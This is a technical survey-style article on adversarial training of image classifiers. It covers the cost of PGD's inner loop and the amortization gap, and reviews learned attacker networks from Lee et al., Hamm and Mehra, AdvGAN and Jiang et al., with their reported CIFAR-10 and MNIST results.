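# Learned attacker networks in adversarial training

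## Adversarial training and the cost of its inner loop

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network classifier harder to fool. At each training step, an attack algorithm searches for the small changes to the input images that most increase the classifier's error, and the classifier then trains on the changed images with their correct labels. This search takes several times as much computation as the rest of the training. Since 2017, several research groups have tried using a second neural network, a *learned attacker*, to find the changes instead. It trains alongside and against the *defending classifier*. How well this can work depends on what the search is for and how exact it has to be.

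### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by altering pixels by no more than the smallest step in an 8-bit image. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they allowed changes of up to a quarter of the pixel range. One of their networks then misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

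Any claim about robustness needs a limit on how far the attack may go. The usual one is the *ε-ball*, the set of perturbations δ that change no pixel by more than ε. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is commonly 8 on the 0–255 scale of pixel values. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the whole defence into one formula:

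min over θ of the mean over (x, y) of [ max over δ in the ε-ball of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here f is the classifier with parameters θ, x is an image, y is its label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, the worst permitted perturbation of one image. The minimum outside is ordinary training on these worst cases. A low value covers even attacks nobody has invented yet, because if the loss is small at the worst point of the ε-ball, it is small everywhere in the ball. But this holds only if training finds the worst point, and for a large network no practical search is guaranteed to find it. The search that runs inside every training step is called the *inner loop*.

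### One step or many

The cheapest search takes a single step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

FGSM moves a pixel with a tiny gradient as far as one with a huge gradient. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no permitted perturbation could raise it more than FGSM's does, and FGSM is exact for logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for FGSM to work on them too. It often does, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later contradicted their explanation by finding that networks were less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

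Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

δₜ₊₁ = clip( δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x + δₜ), y)) )

The step size is α, and "clip" cuts every entry back to the range from −ε to ε. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 from a random starting point. To check how much the starting point matters, they restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several test images. The runs ended at many perturbations that were far apart but had almost the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD does.

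PGD is expensive, so the obvious question is whether FGSM would do for training. Answering it takes two measures. *Clean accuracy* is the share of test images that a classifier gets right without any attack. *Robust accuracy* is the share it gets right under a particular attack, and the figure means little without the name of that attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 in three ways and obtained these accuracies, where PGD-20 means PGD with 20 steps:

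| Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Altered by FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Altered by 7-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Both attacks in the table are *white-box* attacks, meaning that the attacker has the classifier's parameters and can compute its gradients. For the FGSM-trained network, PGD was also a *held-out* attack, one not used in training, and it reduced the network's accuracy to zero. The 95.1% accuracy under FGSM is suspect even without the PGD result, because the network did better on attacked images than on clean ones. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the network overfitting to the restricted set of perturbations that FGSM produces.

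A *transfer attack* exposes the problem more directly. The attacker computes perturbations on another network and applies them to the target without using the target's gradients. When Mądry and colleagues computed FGSM perturbations on a network trained on unaltered images, the FGSM-trained network classified only 53.7% of the perturbed images correctly, against 95.1% when the perturbations came from its own gradients. An attacker without the target's gradients should not do better than one who has them, so the likely cause of such a result is *gradient masking*, in which adversarial examples still exist but the classifier's gradients no longer lead to them. The masking was partial in this case, because PGD, which follows gradients away from the clean image, still found adversarial examples. If PGD fails too, high robust accuracy may reflect a weak attack rather than a robust classifier.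 This is one reason the AutoAttack test suite includes an attack that uses no gradients.

### Counting the passes

Each PGD step needs one forward pass through the classifier to compute the loss and one backward pass to get the gradient for the pixels. Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, give ten as a common number of steps. Each batch then needs ten pairs of passes for the attack and one more pair to update θ. Ordinary training needs only the last pair, so adversarial training takes about eleven times as much computation. This figure is approximate because an attack step needs no gradient for the weights and can skip part of the backward pass. For seven-step PGD, the same count gives a factor of eight, and Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured a little over seven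 times the ordinary training time.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. One pass through them with ten-step PGD takes 500,000 attack gradients, and a run of a hundred such passes takes 50 million. Standard PGD reuses none of this computation. Each time an image comes up again, the search starts from a new random point.

### Why the inner solution has to be close to the maximum

Whether a rough attack gives a roughly correct training signal depends on how it affects the gradient. The outer problem needs the gradient, with respect to θ, of the *worst-case* loss M(θ) = max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y). The maximum makes M hard to differentiate directly, but Danskin's theorem gives a way to compute its gradient. If a single perturbation δ\* reaches the maximum, and L is smooth enough in θ, then the gradient of M equals the gradient of L with δ\* held fixed. One can therefore find the worst perturbation,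 treat the perturbed image as ordinary training data, and take a gradient step.

If the worst-case perturbation δ\* is held fixed while θ varies, the worst-case loss never falls below the loss at δ\*, and the two are equal at the current θ. Two smooth curves that touch without crossing have the same slope where they touch, so the two losses have the same gradient at the current θ. With a weaker perturbation, the curves do not touch there, and their slopes may differ.

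*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a small example. The network has one weight θ and one data point at 0 with target 0. The loss after perturbation is max(θx′, 0)², where x′ can be anywhere between −1 and 1. At θ = 1, the worst perturbation is x′ = 1. The loss there is θ² = 1 and its gradient in θ is 2, so gradient descent shrinks θ as it should. But the slope in x′ is zero at x′ = 0, so a gradient search for the worst perturbation can stop there. At x′ = 0 the loss is 0 for every θ, so its gradient in θ is also 0, and training leaves θ unchanged while the worst-case loss remains at 1.

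*Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a case worse than a zero gradient, which would leave the parameters unchanged. The gradient at a poor perturbation can point away from the gradient at the best one. A training step then increases the loss at the best perturbation, and the parameters may end up cycling.

The theorem's assumptions do not fully hold in practice. Common networks contain units that are not smooth, and PGD finds local maxima, not global ones. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both problems and relied on experiments to show that training worked anyway. They also derived a corollary that, when several perturbations tie for worst, a step against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. A more serious objection came six years later, when Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample to this corollary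 in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*.

This can happen when two perturbations, A and B, tie and have θ-gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 1). A small step against A's gradient lowers the loss at A and raises the loss at B by the same amount, so the worst case gets worse even though the attack was perfect. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, in its account of the result, that the right direction depends on all the tied perturbations together. In the example, 0.6 of A's gradient plus 0.4 of B's gives (0.2, 0.4), and a small step against that lowers both losses. Latorre and colleagues built a training method on such combinations. It helped early in the training of networks with smooth units and without batch normalization, a common rescaling layer. For the usual networks, which have batch normalization and units that are not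 smooth, plain PGD training still did better, and they say that current theory cannot explain why.

So the case for solving the inner problem well rests more on experiments than on the theorem. The FGSM row in the table is the most extreme example. Xiong and Hsieh provide a milder one. On MNIST, they kept PGD but chose the size of each step by a line search, which tries a large step and halves it until the loss rises enough. Robust accuracy rose from 87.33% to 88.71% under ordinary PGD, and from 86.09% to 88.00% under PGD with the same line search. The gain is small and comes from one dataset and one modest network, but it is in the expected direction. The line search was too slow to be practical.

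### One network in place of n searches

PGD treats each training image as a separate problem, even though the problems are related. Xiong and Hsieh observe that they all share the same loss and classifier weights, and differ only in the image and its label. An attack that works on one image of a cat may well work on another.

A learned attacker is a network g, with parameters φ, that exploits this. In its simplest form it takes an image, with or without the label, and outputs a perturbation; some designs also feed it information about the classifier. Jiang and colleagues keep the output inside the ε-ball by ending g with a tanh function, whose values lie between −1 and 1, and multiplying by ε. Both networks then train on one number:

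J(θ, φ) = mean over i of L( f(xᵢ + g(xᵢ, yᵢ)), yᵢ )

The classifier adjusts θ to lower J and the attacker adjusts φ to raise it, usually in alternating steps. A pass through g and an update of φ replace the search inside each training step, and what is learned from one image can be used on all the others because they share φ. Using a version of g that takes a single classifier gradient as input, Jiang and colleagues cut the time per epoch on CIFAR-10 to slightly under half that of PGD training.

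The saving has a price that no amount of training can remove. Whatever g outputs for image i is one of the permitted perturbations, so the loss there is at most the maximum for that image. This holds for every image and every φ. Taking the mean, and then the best φ, gives

max over φ of J(θ, φ) ≤ mean over i of [ max over δ of L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

The right-hand side is the adversarial loss in the min-max objective. The left-hand side is the highest loss a shared attacker can achieve, and the two are equal only if one setting of φ produces a worst-case perturbation for every training image. The difference between them is the *amortization gap*. In practice, φ is also suboptimal because θ keeps changing, so g falls even further short of the maximum loss.

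The term comes from work on variational autoencoders, generative models in which one network estimates the hidden variables behind each data point, replacing a separate optimization for each point. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer et al., 2018) analyses the error that this shortcut causes. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2018) illustrates the gap with an MNIST digit and a model with two hidden variables, where ordinary gradient ascent reaches a better solution than the network's single estimate.

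The gap is easy to calculate for a linear classifier. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, the score of a point is x₁ + x₂, so the weights are (1, 1), and each coordinate can change by at most ε = 0.1. The *margin* is the label times the score, and the classifier is right when the margin is positive. The worst perturbation is (−0.1, −0.1) for a point with label +1 and (0.1, 0.1) for a point with label −1. Both lower the margin by 0.2. This follows the general rule Goodfellow and colleagues give for linear classifiers, that the worst perturbation lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

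The crudest shared attacker applies the same perturbation to every input. If that perturbation is (−0.1, −0.1), the margins of the +1 class fall by 0.2 and those of the −1 class rise by 0.2. With equally many points in each class, the mean margin does not change. The same is true of any other single perturbation.

Suppose one point is at (0.1, 0.05) with label +1 and its mirror image is at (−0.1, −0.05) with label −1, so both have margin 0.15. Separate attacks push both margins to −0.05, and robust accuracy is 0%. The shared perturbation pushes only the +1 point across the decision boundary, so robust accuracy appears to be 50%. The mean logistic loss is 0.621 without attack, 0.718 under separate attacks and 0.626 under the best shared perturbation, which therefore raises the loss by only about a twentieth as much as separate attacks do.

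An attacker that reads the label y can close this gap completely by outputting −0.1 · y in both coordinates. Work on autoencoders and related models has found that such gaps can come from too little capacity or too little information. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) notes that a family of networks with too little capacity cannot represent the map from each input to its own optimum. In *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026), the network is limited by the summary of the data it receives, and a richer summary makes part of the gap shrink much faster as data accumulate.

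Adversarial training differs in that the other network reacts to the gap. Suppose the classifier in the example trains against the fixed perturbation (−0.1, −0.1) and may add a constant to its score. Adding 0.2 cancels the attack exactly, so the classifier gets both perturbed points right. But the unperturbed point with label −1 now has the score −0.15 + 0.2 = 0.05, which the classifier gets wrong. The trained classifier has perfect accuracy against the learned attacker but is worse than the one training started from. The attacker's best reply is to switch to (0.1, 0.1), and the classifier's best reply to that is to subtract 0.2. If each side trains to the end before the other moves, this cycle can repeat forever.

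## 2017: the first generators trained against a classifier

In *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, Lee, Han and Lee (2017) replaced the fast gradient step used in earlier adversarial training with a neural network. They borrowed the set-up of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images, a second learns to tell them from real ones, and the two train in alternation. To their knowledge, they were the first to apply this set-up to adversarial training.

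### A generator fed with the classifier's gradient

Their attack generator G does not receive the image. Its input is Δ, the gradient with respect to the pixels of F_y(x), the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class y. Eight convolutional layers turn Δ into a perturbation with the dimensions of the image. The generator trains to lower this loss:

L_G = F_y(x + G(Δ)) + c_g · ‖G(Δ)‖²

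The first term falls as the classifier loses confidence in the right answer. The second is the sum of the squared pixel changes, multiplied by a constant c_g, and it keeps the perturbation small.

Each training iteration updates the generator and then the classifier. On one batch of images, the generator turns the classifier's gradients into perturbations and takes one step to lower L_G. On a second batch, the generator produces perturbations again, and the classifier takes one step to lower a loss that weights clean and perturbed images equally.

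The constant c_g limits the size of perturbations, as the ε-ball does in other attacks, and it is hard to set. Lee and colleagues warn that a low c_g gives huge perturbations and a high c_g gives none at all. A perturbation lowers the generator's loss only if c_g times its squared size is less than the amount it takes off the clean probability. That probability is at most 1, so the squared size of a useful perturbation must be below 1/c_g. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by the usual 8/255 gives a squared size of about 3. If c_g is above one third, a perturbation that large always raises the loss.

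At the other extreme, the only limit is the tanh function at the generator's output, which allows changes between −1 and 1. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the generator can erase the picture entirely. The classifier then trains on a label for something no longer in the image.

The strength of the attack varies even when c_g is well chosen. If the probability changed linearly with the pixels, the best output would be −Δ/(2c_g), which is the negative gradient, rescaled, so images with larger gradients would get larger perturbations. Lee and colleagues count this variation as an advantage over the fast gradient method, which uses one perturbation size for every image. But it also means that the attack weakens if the classifier's gradients shrink during training, whereas an ε-ball stays the same size.

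The learning rates also conflict with Lee and colleagues' reason for taking only one generator step per iteration, which was that the generator stays near its optimum if the classifier changes slowly enough. The classifier's learning rate was 0.001 and the generator's was 0.000001. Both networks used Adam, an optimizer that moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so the generator's weights moved about a thousand times more slowly than the classifier's. The scheme may have worked anyway because Δ is recomputed from the current classifier, so even a generator that hardly changes produces perturbations that adapt to the classifier.

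### What a single-step test can show

The defending classifier was deliberately small, with seven convolutional layers, and got about 77% of CIFAR-10 test images right after ordinary training. Lee and colleagues first trained a generator against it while keeping the classifier's weights fixed. The generator received a single gradient as input, and at small perturbation sizes it lowered accuracy more than fast gradient attacks of the same size, which use that gradient in one step.

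Their clearest results for joint training are for clean accuracy. Averaged over 50 runs, it rose from 77.5% to 80.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.3% to 50.4% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Fast gradient training reached at most 78.1% and 45.7%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reached 78.5% and 46.3%. These are real gains for a small network, but they are little evidence of robustness. For this comparison, Lee and colleagues chose each method's settings by accuracy on clean validation images, which can favour mild perturbations.

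To test robustness, they attacked each finished classifier with a single gradient step of fixed Euclidean length. They also attacked it with perturbations of the same kind computed on a separate, ordinarily trained network. In both tests, the classifier trained with the generator did better than one trained on FGSM images. Fixing the Euclidean length of the attack may have favored the generator-trained classifier, since the generator's penalty also measures Euclidean size, while FGSM limits the change to each pixel.

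Both tests use only single-step attacks. This is a serious gap because the FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues also did well against a single-step attack but failed completely against multi-step PGD. The transfer test partly checks for gradient masking and showed no sign of it here, since accuracy fell no faster under transferred perturbations than under direct ones. But a transferred single step is a weak attack, and a multi-step attack or a new generator trained against the finished classifier might still find adversarial examples.

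The method didn't save time either. Lee and colleagues report that it took three to four times as long as fast gradient training. Fast gradient training needs at least two pairs of forward and backward passes per batch, while ordinary training needs one, so training with the generator took at least six to eight times as long as ordinary training. Training with seven-step PGD takes about eight times as long as ordinary training.

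### Rounds of attack and retraining

In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra (2017) asked what happens when the attacker moves again after the classifier has trained. They began with plain FGSM on MNIST. They scaled the pixels from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.2 is a tenth of the pixel range. They report error rates, so lower is better for the defender.

At ε = 0.2, FGSM raised the error of an ordinary classifier from 2.6% to 93.3%. Hamm and Mehra then retrained the classifier on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images, and its error on the perturbed images fell to 1.1%. When they computed new FGSM perturbations against the retrained classifier, its error rose to 81.6%. A second retraining brought the error on the new perturbations down to 1.0%, but the classifier lost its defence against the first-round perturbations, on which its error rose from 1.1% to 90.4%.

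They continued for 80 rounds, and it helped. The final classifier had an error of 13.1% under a fresh FGSM attack. At ε = 0.4, though, a fresh attack on the final classifier caused only 3.1% error, while perturbations computed 80 rounds earlier against the undefended classifier caused 68.8%. As in the transfer test by Mądry and colleagues, this suggests gradient masking.

One remedy for the forgetting is to keep the old perturbations. In *A Learning and Masking Approach to Secure Learning*, Nguyen, Wang and Sinha (2017) left the classifier unchanged and put a second network in front of it to clean the images. In each round, they retrained the cleaning network on the perturbations from all earlier rounds. Accuracy on MNIST under fresh FGSM attacks rose from 0.7% to 56.6% in five rounds. On CIFAR-10, the growing training set made the method too computationally demanding within two rounds.

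In the same experiments, Nguyen and colleagues trained a cleaning network on perturbations from the C&W attack, which searches for very small changes. The combined system classified 95.4% of the old C&W images correctly, but only 0.14% of the new ones made by running the attack again. They had also built a learned attacker, but trained their defences on FGSM and C&W rather than on its output.

### AttNet and the order of commitment

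Hamm and Mehra's learned attacker, AttNet, takes an image and its correct label as input, whereas the generator of Lee and colleagues takes a gradient but not the label. AttNet has three fully connected layers of 300 units each, and its output must stay within the ε-ball. Training updates its weights by gradient ascent on the classifier's loss.

On MNIST, the classifier trained for 80 rounds at ε = 0.2 had 13.1% error under FGSM, but 100.0% error under an AttNet trained against the finished classifier. With one pass through a small network, AttNet found adversarial examples for test images it had not trained on, including examples that FGSM's single gradient step had missed. Any robustness the classifier gained over the 80 rounds was therefore mostly specific to FGSM.

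The obvious next step is to train the classifier against AttNet. Hamm and Mehra point out that the goal then depends on who has to commit first. In the notation used above for the two networks' shared loss J(θ, φ), the two orders are related by

max over φ of [ min over θ of J ] ≤ min over θ of [ max over φ of J ]

The attacker chooses φ first on the left, while the defender chooses θ first on the right. Choosing second, with the other's choice known, is never a disadvantage, so the defender's loss is at least as high on the right as on the left.

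In the earlier two-point example, the error is 0% if the defender moves second and 50% if the defender moves first. A defender who moves second can cancel the shared perturbation with a constant and get both points right. If the defender has to choose the constant first, the attacker pushes the scores in the same direction as the constant, or in either direction if the constant is zero. The total shift is then at least 0.2, which is more than the points' margin of 0.15, so one of them is always wrong.

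The second order is the realistic one for a published classifier, because its weights are fixed and anyone who has them can spend as long as they like training an attacker. Ordinary alternating training follows neither order, because it updates each network as if the other were fixed. At best it settles at a *saddle point*, a pair of settings that neither network can improve on alone, and the two-point example has no such pair.

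Hamm and Mehra therefore gave the defender some foresight. Suppose the attacker will answer any θ with one more gradient step of size σ. Differentiating through that step adds a term to the defender's usual gradient, and the added term is the gradient of (σ/2) · ‖∇_φ J‖². So the defender can minimize

J(θ, φ) + (γ/2) · ‖∇_φ J(θ, φ)‖²

where γ sets the weight of the penalty. They used γ = 1. The length of ∇_φ J measures how much the attacker could gain from a small step, and the penalty steers the classifier away from weights where that gain is large. If the attacker had already reached a smooth maximum, its gradient would be zero and the penalty would not alter the defender's step. This is the situation Danskin's theorem describes. The correction is there because a network that takes one step at a time is usually short of its best reply.

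The penalty accounts for only one step by the attacker. In the two-point example with the logistic loss, the constant that exactly cancels the current perturbation also sets the attacker's gradient to zero, so the penalty vanishes even though the classifier is open to the opposite perturbation. Hamm and Mehra acknowledge that they can find only local solutions for deep networks, so their "minimax" classifiers lack the worst-case guarantee that the name suggests.

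They compared training with and without the penalty, and also applied the penalty to training on FGSM images. Both attacks below were computed or trained anew against the finished classifier. The figures are error rates at ε = 0.2 for MNIST and ε = 0.05 for CIFAR-10, where the pixels are again rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, AttNet | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, AttNet |
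|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 93.3% | 99.9% | 76.6% | 50.4% |
| FGSM, with penalty | 2.7% | 95.6% | 48.1% | 34.3% |
| AttNet, alternating | 9.6% | 1.6% | 72.1% | 23.8% |
| AttNet, with penalty | 10.9% | 1.0% | 73.1% | 23.9% |

On MNIST, training against AttNet also made the classifier more robust to FGSM, which was not used in its training, while training on FGSM did almost nothing against AttNet. The penalty made little difference at this ε but mattered at ε = 0.4. There, a new AttNet trained from scratch caused 89.7% error in the classifier from alternating training, even though that classifier had trained throughout against a network of the same design. The error was 36.4% in the classifier trained with the penalty.

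The CIFAR-10 results are more worrying. The classifiers trained against AttNet had an error of about 24% under a fresh AttNet, close to the undefended classifier's 22.2% on clean images, but their error under FGSM was above 70%. That was hardly better than with no defence, and the penalty did not help.

The first row suggests why. Even against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, AttNet caused an error rate of 50.4%, compared with 76.6% for one FGSM step. AttNet has to compress 3,072 pixel values into 300 units per layer and use the same weights for every image. This looks like the amortization gap, and the classifier seems to learn to resist little besides the perturbations AttNet can produce. Hamm and Mehra similarly say that a small class of attacks does not represent the worst attack, while a large class makes training harder. They proposed training against the strongest of several attack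 types at each step, but left this for future work because of the computation required.

The MNIST results are good, but Hamm and Mehra report errors only under FGSM and AttNet. Their tables don't show how the AttNet-trained classifiers would have performed under PGD.

### Generators built as attacks

Other researchers in the same period built generators mainly to attack classifiers that were already trained. Baluja and Fischer published *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017) two months before Lee and colleagues' paper. They trained a separate network for each target class to turn an image into a version that the classifier would wrongly assign to that class, and they kept the classifier's weights frozen.

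The loss again balances closeness to the original image against a particular change in the classifier's output. To define that change, Baluja and Fischer take the classifier's probabilities for the clean image, raise the target class to 1.5 times the current highest value, and rescale the probabilities to sum to one. This keeps the other classes in the same order, which encourages the network to alter the image no more than necessary. The results are as sensitive to the weighting as they were with c_g. On MNIST, lowering the weight on closeness from 0.010 to 0.001 raised one design's success rate from 69.1% to 95.9%, but made the digits less faithful to the originals. At the highest weight, Baluja and Fischer found no zero that their network could alter so that the classifier labeled it a one.

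The success of the generated images also depended heavily on the classifier used in training. One set of networks succeeded on 82.5% of images against that classifier, but on only 7.7% to 28.9% against four others. The rate was 15.7% against one of the four, which differed from the training classifier only in its random starting weights. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that training the generator against several classifiers at once reduces this dependence.

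Baluja and Fischer mention in their introduction that adversarial examples can provide training data where a classifier is weak. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, suggests using their networks in adversarial training because generation takes only one step. The 2019 review still lists a min-max game between a classifier and such a generator as a direction for future research, and calls Hamm's work on the idea preliminary.

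In January 2018, *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced AdvGAN, which adds a third network, a *discriminator*, that learns to tell perturbed images from clean ones. The generator trains to fool both the discriminator and the frozen classifier. Unlike the size penalty of Lee and colleagues, AdvGAN's penalty, max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − c), applies only to perturbations larger than a chosen bound c. On MNIST, the full method succeeded on 98.3% of images. The rate fell to 91.1% without the discriminator, and to 86.2% when an ordinary size penalty also replaced the bounded one.

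AdvGAN could be a strong attack when it had a fixed target and time to train. On the public MNIST classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD, accuracy was 88.9% under AdvGAN and 93.7% under the PGD attack that Xiao and colleagues used for comparison. Excluding the generator's training time, AdvGAN produced 1,000 examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM.

That omission matters for adversarial training, where the classifier changes at every step. In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained generators against undefended MNIST classifiers, then applied the perturbations to adversarially trained versions of those classifiers. The attacks succeeded between 5.6% and 18.7% of the time. This was still higher than for FGSM and an optimization-based attack in eight of the nine comparisons, but a generator that fails more than four times in five would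 be poorly suited to adversarial training unless it also kept training.

Xiao and colleagues call AdvGAN "a promising candidate" for improving adversarial training, but they did not train a defending classifier on its output. The only classifier they trained alongside the generator was a stand-in for one whose weights the attacker could not see. They trained it to imitate the hidden classifier's outputs on the perturbed images. Updating the stand-in and the generator in turn raised the attack's success rate on one CIFAR-10 classifier from 10.3% to 78.5%.

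## 2018–2019: does the attacker need the classifier's gradient?

Hamm and Mehra's AttNet received an image and its label, while the generator of Lee and colleagues received only the classifier's gradient. The two designs differed in too many other ways to show whether the gradient matters. *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang and colleagues, first posted in November 2018) compared attackers with and without the gradient under the same training scheme. The classifier trained against the attacker without the gradient had practically no robustness. But in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019), Wang and Yu trained a classifier against a generator that never received the gradient, and the classifier kept about half of its accuracy under PGD.

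### Three attackers under one scheme

Jiang and colleagues treat adversarial training as a game between a leader and a follower. The classifier leads by committing to weights θ, and the attacker follows with the weights φ\*(θ) that maximize the shared loss J(θ, φ). This is the realistic order from Hamm and Mehra's analysis. The classifier therefore has to choose the θ that minimizes J(θ, φ\*(θ)). Solving for φ\*(θ) from scratch after every change of θ would take too long, so each network takes one step per batch, and the classifier trains against an attacker that has not yet reached φ\*(θ).

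The attacker is a convolutional network. Its first layer has 64 channels and is followed by three residual blocks with 128, 256 and 128 channels, each of which adds its input to its output. The last layer reduces these to the three colour channels. Every layer works at the full resolution of the image. A scaled tanh at the end keeps the output inside the ε-ball.

Jiang and colleagues tried three versions, which differ in what g receives and how often it runs:

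- **Naive** receives only the image, so δ = g(x).
- **Grad** receives the image and the pixel gradient u = ∇ₓL(f(x), y), so δ = g(x, u).
- **2-Step** applies Grad twice with the same φ. The first pass gives δ₀ = g(x, u). The second starts from x + δ₀ with a new gradient u₁ computed there, and δ = clip(δ₀ + g(x + δ₀, u₁)).

2-Step needs the clip because each pass can move a pixel by up to ε, so two passes could move it by up to 2ε. Jiang and colleagues stopped at two passes because training φ requires backpropagating through every pass.

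One training step with Grad goes like this:

1. The classifier processes the clean batch, and a backward pass gives the gradient u for every image.
2. The attacker turns the images and gradients into perturbations.
3. The classifier processes the perturbed images. A backward pass from their loss gives the gradients for both networks, and the classifier steps down the loss while the attacker steps up it.

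That makes two pairs of forward and backward passes through the classifier, plus one pair through g. The Naive variant skips the first classifier pair, while the 2-Step variant adds one more classifier gradient and one more use of g. By comparison, FGSM training needs two classifier pairs and ten-step PGD training needs eleven.

An attacker network that receives the gradient as input needs only very simple weights to be usable. If g used only the gradient and computed ε · tanh(k · u) with a large constant k, its output would be almost exactly the FGSM perturbation. The convolutional layers can improve on FGSM by combining the gradient at each pixel with information from surrounding pixels.

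The gradient also lets the attack adapt when the classifier changes. In the earlier two-point example, the classifier escaped a fixed perturbation by adding a constant to its score. This doesn't work against ε · tanh(k · u), because whatever the constant is, the loss gradient points toward lower scores for a point labelled +1 and toward higher scores for a point labelled −1. The attack still reduces both margins by 0.2, without any change to φ.

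Naive has to store everything about the classifier in φ, so its attack becomes outdated whenever θ changes. It also doesn't receive the label, which Grad gets indirectly because u depends on y. Comparing Naive with Grad therefore doesn't separate the effect of information about the classifier from the effect of the label.

### What the three attackers achieved

The main experiments used WRN-34-10, a wide residual network with 34 layers, and trained it from scratch for 100 epochs (passes through the training images). The limit ε was 0.031 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is about 8/255. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies, where "own attacker" means the learned attacker from the same training run:

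| Trained against | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | C&W | Own attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 94.53% | 0.01% | – | – | – |
| Grad | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 53.5% | 49.68% |
| 2-Step | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 57.07% | 52.71% |
| PGD (copied figure) | 87.30% | 47.04% | – | – | – |

The classifier trained against Naive is close to an undefended one. On a poster about the same work, Jiang and colleagues report 95.22% clean accuracy for ordinary training, less than a point above the Naive-trained classifier's. Training against Naive did add a little robustness. In a transfer test with a smaller version of the attackers, a Naive-trained classifier had 25.95% accuracy on PGD perturbations computed on an ordinary network, compared with 5.60% for an undefended classifier and 84.73% for a PGD-trained one. Jiang and colleagues caution that transfer results vary a lot, but these differences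 are large.

Jiang and colleagues blame unstable training, which they attribute to the missing gradient. In their poster, they write that the image-only attacker "lacks the interaction with classifier f". They don't report how the finished classifier performs against Naive itself or against a fresh Naive attacker. Without those two numbers, one can't tell whether Naive's perturbations had become weak or were strong in a narrow way that the classifier had learned to resist. Their released code doesn't help, since it lists training scripts for Grad and 2-Step but none for Naive.

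Grad and 2-Step look much better, though the comparison with PGD training on CIFAR-10 is inexact. Jiang and colleagues copied the 47.04% for PGD training and credited it to Mądry and colleagues, instead of training that classifier under their own settings. The figure also differs slightly from the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported under PGD-20 for a network with the same clean accuracy. The lead of four to seven points for Grad and 2-Step could therefore come partly from a different training schedule.

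The CIFAR-100 results are better evidence because they trained the PGD baseline themselves, with ten steps and the same number of epochs. Its accuracy under PGD-20 was 23.75%, compared with 28.67% for Grad and 31.03% for 2-Step. Under PGD-100, the three had 22.06%, 26.69% and 29.75%. The advantage was about as large as on CIFAR-10, and longer attacks did not remove it. Clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 62.18% with Grad and 60.95% with 2-Step, compared with 62.68% with PGD training.

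The last column of the CIFAR-10 table best shows how strong the attackers are. Grad computes one classifier gradient per image and reduces its own classifier's accuracy to 49.68%, lower than PGD does with twenty gradients. 2-Step, which uses two gradients, also beats PGD-20 on its own classifier. PGD-100 is stronger than both, but only by 2.0 points against the Grad-trained classifier and 0.6 points against the 2-Step-trained one, so neither attacker had become weak by the end of training. These figures don't measure the amortization gap, because PGD-100 is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation either.

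Jiang and colleagues also checked for gradient masking. More PGD steps lowered accuracy further, as they should. Trying 100,000 random perturbations per image left accuracy at 82.67% for the Grad-trained classifier and 83.10% for the 2-Step-trained one, so random search found little that gradient search had missed. These checks are sensible, but random points in 3,072 dimensions are a very weak attack. The PGD runs also started within 0.0001 of the clean image, so they explored little of the ε-ball beyond one path.

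### What the attackers saved

In the published version, *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2021), they claim an advantage over existing adversarial training in both accuracy and computing time. They measured the time per epoch on a single graphics card. The last two columns below follow from those measurements:

| CIFAR-10 training | Seconds per epoch | Multiple of ordinary training | Hours for 100 epochs |
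|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 106.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Naive | 293.7 | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| Grad | 617.5 | 5.8 | 17.2 |
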